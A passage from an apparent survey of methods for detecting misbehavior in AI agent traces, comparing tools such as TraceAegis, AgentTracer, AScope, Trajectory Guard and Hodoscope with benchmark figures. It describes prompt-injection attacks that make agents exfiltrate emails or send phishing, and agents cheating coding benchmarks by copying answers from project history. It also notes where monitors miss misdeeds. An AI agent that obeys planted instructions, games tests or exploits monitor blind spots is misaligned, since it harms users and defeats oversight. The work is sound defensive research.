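A language model then writes a rule for each type of unit. If earlier patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopedics, the rule lists both symptoms as conditions for that department. A new run must first pass a structural check, which looks for unfamiliar units. It must then pass a semantic check, in which a language model decides whether the conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist passes the structural check but fails the semantic check.

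Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a benchmark from this agent and one that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. Half of the abnormal runs contain unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half follow familiar sequences but make the wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table shows F1 scores for five language models judging runs directly and for TraceAegis using the same models.

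| Language model | Hospital, direct | Hospital, TraceAegis | Purchasing, direct | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

TraceAegis did better in every comparison. For the purchasing agent, it found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five models. The number of familiar sequences it found varied by model, from 64 of 150 with Gemma to 130 with GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. GPT-OSS had found only 13 of those 150 when judging directly.

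The execution units contributed more than the written conditions. Without the units, F1 for the hospital agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek. Without the conditions, it fell only to 0.89 and 0.91. When the units were missing, the model had to summarize whole runs, and it mixed several departments into one muddled rule.

False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the F1 scores. The results for the hospital agent imply that half of the test runs were abnormal and that TraceAegis with GPT-OSS flagged about 7.7% of the normal runs, compared with 2% for GPT-OSS alone. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, precision would be about 11% for TraceAegis and about 28% for GPT-OSS alone. TraceAegis would still find more of the abnormal runs, but someone would have to read many more normal ones. The tests also didn't include simpler sequence methods,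 such as short windows or automata, so they don't show how much of the improvement requires execution units.

In a trial at a technology company, attackers targeted an agent that looks for security flaws in software. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. Another attack kept the order of steps the same but replaced an ordinary link with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks on the path of a run (94.3%). Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't report how many normal runs it flagged in this trial.

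### Tasks without a standard procedure

Both benchmark agents follow a fixed workflow. An agent that has to find out why a website is slow may inspect the database, the network or the code, and one discovery can change everything it does next. A model loose enough to allow all of this may also accept misbehavior, as with the automata in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Bezerra, Wainer and van der Aalst (2009) describe the same conflict in businesses, where flexible systems let employees adapt quickly but also leave room for fraud.

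One solution is to state only the constraints that matter instead of modeling the whole process. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) calls this the declarative approach. A constraint might require one step before another or forbid two steps in the same case, and anything the constraints don't rule out is allowed. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks from written procedures because agents can complete a task correctly in several ways. In one of its scenarios, an employee wants a monitor that is already in stock, so any run that creates a purchase order for it breaks the rules, whatever else the agent does.

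*AgentLTL* turns constraints into a score similar to fitness:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints / total weight of all constraints).

The list of violated constraints can serve as a signature, just as a list of deviations can. But some constraints can't be judged until the run is over. If every search must eventually lead to a citation, the agent can always add the citation later, so a monitor can't block a violation as it happens. The approach also finds only violations of written rules, whereas checking against a full model can catch a step that nobody thought to forbid.

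### Several agents working on one case

Treating each run as a case can hide misbehavior that involves several agents. In the earlier example, where an old solution passed from one run to another through a notes file, each run may fit its own model. But combining everything into one case puts unrelated steps by different agents next to each other, so their accidental order looks like part of the process.

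Object-centric process mining lets an event belong to several objects at once, such as an order, an invoice and a shipment in a business. For agents, the objects could be the agents themselves, the files they use and the customers they serve. If an investigator follows the notes file instead of either agent, the copying appears as one sequence. The log must identify the file in both runs, and somebody has to decide which objects are worth following. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which a program judges each agent's part separately and combines the results with information about the whole run.

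### Misdeeds that fit the model

An agent can follow the correct procedure and still do something wrong. Suppose the procedure is to open a ticket, look up the customer and send a reply, and an agent takes these steps in order but looks up the wrong customer's records. The run still aligns with the model without any deviations, so its fitness is 1.

Conformance checking has long had the weakness of focusing on the order of activities. In *Conformance checking*, Dunzer and Matzner (2020) reviewed 37 publications and found that the techniques share this focus, although process mining can also examine people's roles and how long steps take. In *Linking Data and Process Perspectives for Conformance Analysis*, Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues describe a related split in auditing, where existing methods check either which data people accessed or which activities they performed. But access to the wrong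 customer's records is suspicious only when considered together with the ticket.

The semantic check in TraceAegis partly connects the two, since its conditions come from the tools' inputs and outputs. But those conditions summarize earlier runs, so they would include any misbehavior that was routine at the time.

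## Comparing what each step depended on

Sequence methods and process models rely mainly on the order of steps, which can mislead. Neighboring steps may be unrelated, as when an agent reads a README and then opens an old solution, and distant steps may be closely linked, as when an agent's fortieth call uses a customer number from its second result. Wu and colleagues, who built the AgentTrails prototype, give both as reasons why a chronological log makes it hard to see how the parts of an agent's work are related.

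A dependency graph shows these links directly. Each node is a step, and an edge runs from each step to any later step that used its output. Researchers who analyze computer programs have drawn such graphs since the 1980s, as Zhao notes in *GRADE* (2026).

### Building the graph

The agent that must write `route.py` itself instead copies the reference answer from the project's history. It lists the saved versions, opens one and writes the file. Opening a version requires an ID from the list, and the file contains code from that version, so the steps form a chain.

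To find the core of a longer run, a program starts at a step of interest, here the write, and follows the edges backward. It keeps every step it reaches and drops the rest.

| Run | Steps in order | Core graph |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | list versions, open old version, write `route.py` | list versions → open old version → write `route.py` |
| Copying, padded | read README, list versions, read style guide, open old version, write `route.py` | the same |
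| Copying, padded and reordered | list versions, open old version, read style guide, read README, write `route.py` | the same |
| Honest | list versions, read `graph.py`, write `route.py` | read `graph.py` → write `route.py` |

The honest run is closer to the first copying run by Levenshtein distance (0.33) than either padded version is (0.40), but the core graphs group the runs correctly.

The graph also handles steps that can happen in either order. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues' hospital agent sends a patient to orthopedics and psychiatry, both calls depend on the list of departments but not on each other. The calls become two branches from the same node, whichever came first. Mazurkiewicz's rule requires someone to specify that independence in advance.

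A program can also drop any step whose output no later step used, so nobody has to decide which steps are irrelevant. It will sometimes drop a step that mattered, such as reading a policy that the agent then obeyed without repeating its words in a later call. Somebody also has to choose the step to trace back from, and the trace misses any misbehavior whose result no later step used.

### How programs find the edges

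Logs rarely record which earlier result a step used, so Zhao grades each edge by its evidence. An edge is "observed" if the log shows the access, "declared" if developers added logging for it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption.

Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same thing. In one set of customer-service runs, Zhao linked each important database write to every earlier database read, because the log didn't show which read the agent had used. In coding runs, Zhao linked each use of a file to the most recent earlier use of that file. This rule could miss the copying, because the agent reads the code from the version history but writes it to `route.py`.

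The weakest assumption is that each step used every earlier one. The graph of an n-step run then has n(n − 1)/2 edges, so every ten-step run has 45, and the graph contains no information beyond the run's length.

Another approach is to look for text from one step's result in a later step's arguments. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) adds an edge if a later call contains the first 50 characters of a result, or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. A common word can therefore create a false edge. The method skips results longer than 1,000 characters to avoid accidental matches, but an old solution could easily be that long, and the method would then miss the edge that reveals the copying.

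A language model can remove some false matches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, first search for values shared between steps, ignoring very short ones and common words such as "true". A model then judges whether the agent got the value from the earlier result or already knew it, for example from the user. People agreed with 96% of a sample of 50 edges that the model had accepted. This check measures precision but not recall, so it doesn't show how many dependencies the method misses. If an agent rewords what it read, for example, the search finds no shared value and the pair never reaches the model.

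AgentTrails combines these methods. It first adds edges where a call names a file, web address or ID from an earlier result. It then lists weaker candidates, such as shared search terms or table columns, and lets a language model propose changes to the graph. A program rejects any change that would make a step depend on a later one. The graph records the three kinds of evidence separately, so an investigator can check how well supported an edge is. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 edges by hand in ten runs as a reference, but have not yet published a full evaluation.

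Some steps belong together without exchanging any data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to download a program and upload it to a repository. Instructions hidden on the download page make it register an attacker's access key, fetch the user's emails, verify the account and clear its own memory. Fetching the emails and clearing the memory take no arguments, so searching for shared values cannot connect them to the other steps.

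AgentTracer instead uses a language model to extract what led to each call from the agent's written reasoning. Starting from a call already considered suspicious, it traces the attack back to its source. In a test on 100 attacks, it found the step where the malicious text entered in 91% of cases and recovered 90% of the malicious calls. When Yao and colleagues replaced its graph with one that only linked neighboring calls, the figures fell to 74% and 59%.

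The model sometimes names the wrong source or treats two names for the same thing as different things. The method also depends on logged reasoning, which can be misleading or incomplete. Yao and colleagues guard against invented steps by keeping only links that correspond to successful calls, but this filter doesn't recover links that the reasoning omits.

### Testing whether the right edges matter

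A detector that uses a dependency graph may do well for reasons unrelated to the dependencies. Zhao tested this on 3,114 runs from six datasets by predicting which runs had failed. The baseline used only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four measures of the graph:

- the number of edges per step
- the length of the longest chain
- the largest share of the run that relies directly on one step
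- the largest share of the run on which one step relies

These raised the AUROC by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 on three datasets and did not help on the other three.

Zhao then used a program to rewire the graphs, keeping the number of earlier sources for each step but changing which steps they were. Zhao had predicted that the real graphs would do better. The average difference in AUROC was −0.0003, and no dataset showed a reliable advantage for the real edges. On one dataset, even graphs that linked every step to all earlier ones scored 0.828, compared with 0.804 for the real graphs.

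This result is weaker evidence against signatures than it may seem. The rewiring cannot change two of the four measures, and none of the four records what the steps were, so the measures can't distinguish a file that depends on an old solution from one that depends on a README. The test also concerned failure rather than misbehavior. Still, it is a good check for researchers to run before they credit a detector's success to dependencies.

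### Comparing two graphs

Graph edit distance extends the Levenshtein distance to graphs. It is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and replacements of nodes and edges that turn one graph into another. *BPMN Assistant* (2025) uses it to compare business process diagrams, with a weight of 1 for each insertion or deletion. A language model first gives equivalent labels, such as "Submit Order" and "Send Order", the same symbol, so that differences in wording don't add to the distance.

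Suppose that replacing a node also costs 1. Turning the core graph of the copying run into that of the honest run then costs 3: replacing "open old version" with "read `graph.py`", deleting "list versions", and deleting its edge. Yang and colleagues convert the distance d into a similarity by dividing it by the number of nodes V and edges E in both graphs:

similarity = 1 − d / (V₁ + V₂ + E₁ + E₂) = 1 − 3/8 = 0.63.

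Exact graph edit distance is NP-hard, so no known method computes it quickly for every pair of large graphs. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026), which compares graphs of language models' reasoning, approximates it by pairing nodes whose embeddings are close and matching the edges separately. This is much faster, and it doesn't penalize two pieces of reasoning for having the same dependencies in a different order.

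A method can use graph edit distance without using the dependencies between steps. *Skill Transfer* (2026) compares strong and weak agents by treating each run as a chain of steps in time order, which reduces graph edit distance to ordinary sequence alignment. It adds a useful form of partial credit based on two-level labels. Replacing a step with one from the same broad category but a different narrow one adds 0.5 to the distance, and replacing it with one from a different broad category adds 1.

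Graph edit distance, like other distances between whole runs, lets ordinary work outweigh a small misdeed. Subgraph matching instead searches a large graph for a small pattern. A signature for copying could be "open reference answer → write required file". A run matches if it contains both steps with an edge between them, however much else the agent did. This search is also hard in the worst case, but patterns of two or three labeled steps are quick to find.

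If the agent saves the old solution in `notes.md` and reads it back before writing `route.py`, no direct edge connects the solution to the final file, so a pattern that requires one will miss this case. An investigator can allow any path between the two steps, but longer paths also connect steps that influenced each other only slightly.

### Merging similar steps across runs

Rather than compare runs two at a time, AgentTrails can merge several into one graph. It describes each call by its tool name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbors in the graph, the original sources of its data, and keywords. For two calls i and j, the similarity is

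S(i, j) = Σ wₘ sₘ(i, j),

where sₘ is the similarity on feature m, from 0 to 1, and the weights wₘ add up to 1. The program groups similar calls and turns each group into a single node, then combines edges that connect the same groups.

This can match steps with different names. With five equally weighted features, a `git show` command and an "open version" call that do the same thing could score 0.8 despite their different names, if the other four features matched perfectly. But the best weights are unknown, and Wu and colleagues have not measured how often the program merges the wrong steps.

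Each merged node and edge lists the runs that contain it, which helps a person find unusual branches. In one example with three runs of a gene-analysis task, the best run followed a direct path from data to result, while the others contained detours. A branch that appears in only one run may be misbehavior, a mistake or an unusual but sound method.

### Similar habits in different models

Yang and colleagues developed Action Graph Similarity to detect distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. They wanted to know whether the resulting agents also share habits that their tasks do not require. Their graph connects two calls when one used data from the other. It also connects neighboring calls when no data dependency already leads into the later one. The measure is the average of three scores.

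The score for optional tools is the share of them that both models used or both skipped. For each task, a tool counts as mandatory if every model that succeeded used it, and as optional if only some did. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first.

The score for local habits uses three rates: how often an agent reads data immediately after changing something, how often it does so immediately before, and how often it retries a tool after an error. The score for reuse of outputs also has three parts:

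- the share of calls after the first that use an earlier result
- the length of the longest chain of dependencies
- among results that later calls use, the share that at least two calls use

For both of these scores, a program treats each model's three numbers as a vector and computes the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

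Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode. The tasks came from τ-bench and τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The researchers used 50 tasks from each area. A language model also rated how similar the agents' wording was, from 1 to 5. Here are eight of the models:

| Model | Optional tools | Local habits | Reuse of outputs | Average | Wording |
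|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2, thinking | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 71.2% | 92.3% | 78.5% | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
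| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 2.87 |

Kimi-K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was more similar to the reference model than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 was, both in which optional tools it used and in how it reused outputs. This is consistent with Moonshot having trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's outputs, but doesn't prove it.

Across the 16 models from other companies, the average score and the wording score had a correlation of 0.491, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (r² = 0.24). That supports treating wording and behavior as partly separate information. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's actions resembled Claude's more than GPT-5's did, but its wording resembled Claude's slightly less. With only 16 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8 (p = 0.054). The correlation is also between scores for whole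 models, so we can't use it to estimate how often two instances of the same misdeed differ in wording.

Steps that every successful agent must take make unrelated agents look alike, so removing mandatory tools made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues included these tools, the optional-tool scores of three models from other companies rose by an average of 12.2 percentage points, while Opus 4.1's score stayed the same. The gap between Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 20.8 points to 5.

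An investigator could use the same idea to remove routine work before comparing suspicious runs. But misbehavior can be the only way to pass a test, as in Vaid's experiments with a faulty one. If passing counted as success and all the passing runs shared a cheating step, a program would treat that step as mandatory and remove it.

To check the measure, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 200 of Claude's runs. Its average similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Similarity based on graph edit distance rose for both models, by 0.23 and 0.20, so that score mostly reflected general improvement. The reuse score also rose for both. The contrast between the two models came mainly from tool choice and local habits rather than dependencies.

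The framework matters as well. In a small test with 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a basic framework and 76% in OpenHands, which gives agents more instructions.

Action Graph Similarity is not a misbehavior detector, because it ignores what the agent reused, which is the only thing that makes a run misbehavior in this example. For the invented runs above, the three reuse numbers are (1, 2, 0) for the copying run, (0.5, 2, 0) for its padded version and (0.5, 1, 0) for the honest run. The copying and honest vectors point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1, while the two copying runs score only 0.98.

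### Joining tool calls to system events

A graph built from tool calls can't show what happened inside a call such as `python fix.py`. *AgentSpy* (2026) captures this activity by recording the system calls of the agent and every program it starts. Its graph has the agent at the center, connected to each program it ran, file it opened and computer it contacted. The graph has no edges between files, so it can't show that data from one ended up in another.

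*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins both kinds of record. Its system, AScope, matches agents' messages and tool calls to operating-system events by time. The resulting graph can show a request passing from one agent to another, then to a program, a file and an outside address.

In one example, an email with hidden instructions reaches a planning agent, which gets a second agent to fetch employees' addresses from a database and a third to send those employees phishing messages. Each action looks like ordinary office work, and the attack becomes visible only when somebody connects the actions into a path.

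AScope uses a language model to find sensitive data, such as passwords, in the logs. Each event gets a risk score w that depends on the data, the type of action and whether the destination is trusted. A path's score is

Σ γ^(T − tᵢ) w(eᵢ),

where tᵢ is the time of event eᵢ, T is the time of the last event, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give earlier events less weight. A second model then examines the riskiest paths. It checks whether they fit the user's request, send sensitive data to untrusted places or give an agent powers it shouldn't have.

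Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten staged attacks. The table gives the number of agents, programs, files and addresses involved in the attacks, and the number of complete attack paths.

| | Present | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items involved in an attack | 72 | 55 | 2 | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Complete attack paths | 23 | 13 | 3 | 81.3% | 56.5% | 66.7% |

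Removing the graph lowered the F1 score for items from 85.3% to 21.9%. This is strong evidence that the connections helped the model, at least in these scenarios. But there were only ten scenarios, and all of them contained attacks, so we can learn little from the test about how often AScope would flag a harmless run.

A second test suggests that false alarms could be a problem. It used 645 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. AScope caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks but also flagged 81 of the other 357 runs (22.7%). An existing detector called AlignmentCheck caught as many attacks and flagged 9.8% of the other runs. Some of the flagged runs did contain attacks, but ones that had failed. Cai and colleagues suggest that system events would help separate failed attacks from successful ones, but they couldn't check this here because the AgentDojo logs contain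 no system events.

### Do attacks share a structure?

Research on host security, the protection of individual computers, suggests that dependencies could reveal recurring attacks. In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied graphs of programs, files and network connections. They split the graphs of attacks into pieces and compared these with pieces of normal activity. Pieces of different attacks were similar in structure and differed from normal activity, but names and other descriptive details didn't clearly separate attacks from normal activity.

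Their explanation is that an attacker can easily rename a file but can't easily change the causal path without breaking the attack. A malicious program still has to get onto the computer, start, and contact its owner. They assume the logs are complete. They support the observation with plots of embeddings, not with a test of how well structure alone identifies new attacks.

Zavrak's results suggest that this doesn't carry over directly to agents. The main dataset contained 605 normal runs and 3,797 attacked ones, which Zavrak turned into graphs with edges for order and shared data. Detectors given these graphs without the content of the calls reached an AUROC of only about 0.64. Their input included which tools the agent used, how long the results were, and a numerical code for the arguments.

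When Zavrak added embeddings of the arguments and results, the best graph-based neural network reached 0.917. A simpler method that pooled the embeddings and ignored the edges did better, at 0.975.

However, graph structure was good at identifying the task. The AUROC without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when runs of the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data. An investigator who finds that suspicious runs have similar graphs should therefore check whether the agents were doing the same task.

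The dataset partly explains these findings. Its attacks change a call's arguments, its results or both, for example by replacing one file path with another, so they often leave the structure intact. The attacked runs all came from one model, while the normal runs came from eight, so the content-based detectors may have learned to recognize that model's style as well as the attacks.

The host-security observation is more likely to hold when an agent's misbehavior requires several connected steps, as in Cai and colleagues' scenarios. It fails when changing one value, such as the recipient of an email, turns normal work into misbehavior, because the graph's structure stays the same.

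## Learned vectors and clusters of runs

Zavrak's detectors worked best with embeddings of what the tool calls contained. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers. With one vector for each run, a program could compare any two runs in a single calculation and sort thousands of them into groups before anyone had written a signature. Researchers make such vectors mainly by choosing the numbers by hand, averaging the embeddings of the steps, or training a neural network to process the steps in order.

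### Twelve hand-chosen numbers

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) describes each run of a coding agent with twelve numbers. These include the number of steps, the average message length, the shares of steps spent searching, viewing files, editing and testing, the share of steps with errors, and the longest streak of identical messages.

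The numbers have very different scales, so a run's 80 steps would drown out a share between 0 and 1. Banerjee and Raichura therefore trained a model to predict from the twelve numbers whether a run had solved its task. They then used a method called SHAP to split each prediction among the features:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₂.

Here f(x) is the predicted log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), φ₀ is a baseline, and each other φ is the amount by which one feature raised or lowered the prediction. These twelve contributions form the run's vector. Two runs have a cosine similarity near 1 if the same features raised or lowered both predictions in similar proportions. The average similarity over all pairs of an agent's runs measures how consistently the agent works.

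With the SHAP vectors, on 9,191 runs by six agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.83 and an agent built on the largest Llama model scored 0.07. When Banerjee and Raichura instead compared the original twelve numbers, rescaled to have the same spread, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama agents no longer stood apart. So whether an agent's runs look alike depends heavily on how the vectors were made. The predictor behind the SHAP vectors was also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.69.

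Banerjee and Raichura also grouped the runs with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places a chosen number of centers among the vectors, then repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest center and moves each center to the average of its vectors. With three centers, one cluster held short runs with few errors, which averaged 21 steps and succeeded 35% of the time. Another held long runs with many errors, which averaged 104 steps and succeeded 7% of the time. The third held short runs with very long messages, and 18% of those runs succeeded. The clusters overlap, and two clusters scored better than three on a standard measure of separation.

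These are styles of work, not misconduct. The twelve numbers don't record which file an agent opened or what it found there, so an agent that copies an old solution would probably land among the short, successful runs. Copying saves time. Zhong and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.5's runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds when Commit0's maintainers deleted the project history.

### How averaging hides a bad step

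Embeddings of the steps keep more of what happened. The simplest way to combine them is to average them:

v = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n,

where eᵢ is the embedding of step i. If an agent replaces one step e with a different step e′, the average moves by (e′ − e)/n. In a run of five steps, that is a fifth of the difference between the two steps. In a run of 100 steps, it is a hundredth, and ordinary variation in the other 99 can easily outweigh it. The average also ignores order, as the Jensen-Shannon distance does.

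*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three standard anomaly detectors that need no labeled faults on averaged vectors. The best had an F1 of 0.69 and found only 57% of the faulty runs. The other two scored 0.55 and 0.53. The test contained 1,000 good runs and 836 faulty ones, so a program that flagged every run would have scored 0.63.

Averaging loses less information when the evidence is spread over the whole run. That may be why pooled embeddings worked well on Zavrak's dataset, where one model's style could have appeared in every step of the attacked runs. Averaging can still hide misbehavior that occupies only one or two steps.

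### Training a network on good runs

Advani's own detector, Trajectory Guard, processes the steps in order. One part turns the task embedding into 128 numbers. Another part, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), takes in the step embeddings one at a time and updates a 128-number summary of the run. A third part then tries to rebuild the sequence of step embeddings from that summary.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss with two parts:

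L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild.

The first part teaches the network which runs belong to which tasks. Let d(t, s) be the distance between a task t and its own run s, and let s′ be the run of some other task. In its standard form, this loss is

L_match = max(0, d(t, s) − d(t, s′) + 1).

If the task is 0.4 from its own run and 0.9 from the other run, the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the other run is at least 1 farther from the task than its own run is. The network trains on 16 tasks at a time and uses the runs of the other 15 as the wrong answers for each task, so training doesn't require collecting examples of misbehavior.

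The second part, L_rebuild, is the average squared difference between the real step embeddings and the rebuilt ones. The network trains only on good runs, so it learns to rebuild normal sequences well and tends to do worse on strange ones.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs. F1 was 0.82 with only the matching part and 0.75 with only the rebuilding part. With both, it was 0.92 in this comparison and on the final test. The two parts evidently catch different faults. The matching part should catch a sensible plan for the wrong task, while the rebuilding part should catch a muddled plan even when it suits the task.

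However, the faults in this test were artificial, because Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into each good run. In a telephone company's customer-service task, for example, it added a search for new applications to download. In a task about new music, it closed the music app halfway through. Such steps have little to do with the task, which makes them easier to notice. An agent that copies the reference answer takes steps closely related to its task, so the matching part would probably rate the run as a good fit.

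Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 runs from Who&When, a set of failures in systems with several agents. Neither collection contained normal runs, so these figures measure only recall, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The network was trained on two other datasets, so it may also flag runs only because their format is unfamiliar.

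Judging by its precision and recall on the main test, Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of the good runs. If 1% of an agent's runs were faulty, about 15% of the runs Trajectory Guard flagged would actually be faulty.

The network's F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because it compresses a run of any length into 128 numbers. Eleven steps is still short for a coding agent, since even the short runs in Banerjee and Raichura's first cluster averaged 21 steps.

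Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while four language models that Advani used as judges took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. One of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, had a higher F1 than Trajectory Guard (0.95 versus 0.92), and GPT-4o Mini tied with it.

### Finding the faulty step

A single vector for a run doesn't show where the run went wrong. TrajAD, the detector that Liu and colleagues trained on runs with inserted faults, takes the run as text instead of a vector. It is a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step.

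With this training, Qwen3-4B's F1 rose from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the share of faults it correctly located rose from 5.5% to 53.8%. A fault counted as correctly located only if the model named the right step and its description resembled the actual error. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models often guessed the right step number without identifying what was wrong there.

On a kind of task left out of its training data, the model detected faults almost as well but was worse at locating them. When Liu and colleagues left out household tasks, F1 on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the share of faults located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. A larger model with 8 billion parameters did no better than the smaller one. As with Trajectory Guard, another model had generated the faults.

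TrajAD labels each run only "normal" or "anomaly", so two runs with the same label may have nothing else in common. An investigator looking for recurring misbehavior needs to know which kind of fault each run contains.

### A bank of recurring mechanisms

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to learn the kinds of fault along with the detector. A second language model, the observer, reads the log, and the system records the numbers inside that model at each step. Researchers have found that these numbers reflect general concepts as well as particular words. The system then compares each step with a "bank" of eight learned patterns, which Li and colleagues call mechanisms.

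Each mechanism has a center, which represents a typical step, and a few directions in which such steps tend to vary. A step matches a mechanism strongly if its vector points in a similar direction to the center and the remaining difference lies along those directions. A GRU then tracks how the matches change from step to step and updates a risk score. Li and colleagues had to label only whole runs as safe or unsafe, not individual steps.

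To find out what each mechanism had captured, they collected the steps that matched it most strongly and summarized the patterns by hand. The table covers seven of the eight mechanisms.

| What the steps have in common | Share from unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Search returns the wrong pages, and the agent keeps collecting data from them | 96.7% |
| A tool repeatedly returns irrelevant output, and the agent retries | 90.0% |
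| Access to data fails, and the agent continues its analysis | 90.0% |
| The agent relies on data it collected unreliably | 83.3% |
| The agent uses login details and reaches more sensitive accounts | 56.7% |
| The agent gathers information early in a task | 56.7% |
| The agent continues after partial or unreliable results | 46.7% |

These patterns describe conduct more than subject matter, and several could recur in very different tasks. But about half of the runs in this benchmark were unsafe, so the last three rows are close to what chance would produce. They include using login details to reach sensitive accounts, the pattern that sounds most like misbehavior. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each is probably based on only about 30 steps. The top four rows all involve a tool failing or returning bad data, and their connection with unsafe runs could come partly from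 how the benchmark's designers created those runs.

The mechanisms are also weak evidence on their own. Using only them, the detector had an F1 of 67.2%, while one language model that flagged every run scored 66.2%. The observer's internal numbers alone gave 76.9%, and adding the mechanisms raised this to 86.3%. The mechanisms evidently help, but a match with one of them is not a reliable signature.

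A version of the system trained on the first benchmark still flagged more than 90% of the unsafe runs on other benchmarks, but its overall accuracy was 69% on one and 77% on another. Versions trained on those two benchmarks reached 82% and 95%. Since the version trained on the first benchmark missed few unsafe runs, most of its additional mistakes must have been false alarms.

### Comparing groups of runs

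Hodoscope, the tool by Zhong and colleagues, leaves the verdict to a person and only chooses what that person should read first. It works on single actions and needs at least two groups of runs, such as those of two models on one benchmark. It processes them in four stages:

1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on why. It leaves out the names of files, functions and projects, so a search for a function in one program gets nearly the same summary as a similar search in another.
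2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. The program repeats actions from small groups while drawing the map so that large groups don't dominate it.
4. The program estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.

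At a point p on the map, the result for group g is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ f_h(p),

where f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every other group h. Suppose there are three models, and in the region where agents read the project's history their densities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. For the first model, Δ is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27, and the map shows the region in red. If all three models had a density of 0.30, Δ would be zero and nothing would stand out.

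A reviewer can explore the map or read actions in a suggested order. To choose the next action, the program multiplies each candidate's distance from the nearest action already on the list by a weight based on Δ. This keeps the reviewer from reading many similar actions.

This is how Zhong and colleagues discovered that agents could copy the removed code on Commit0. A cluster of actions involving the project's history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, the model whose score fell most after the history was removed. The other four affected models lost about 12 percentage points each. The flaw was visible on the map because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it much more than the other models did.

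They also tested the method on two known problems. For the first, they compared GPT-5's actions on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, with its actions on the original, solvable tasks. For the second, they compared IQuest-Coder-V1, which had run SWE-bench with future fixes accidentally left in the repository history, with four other models. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case.

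| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
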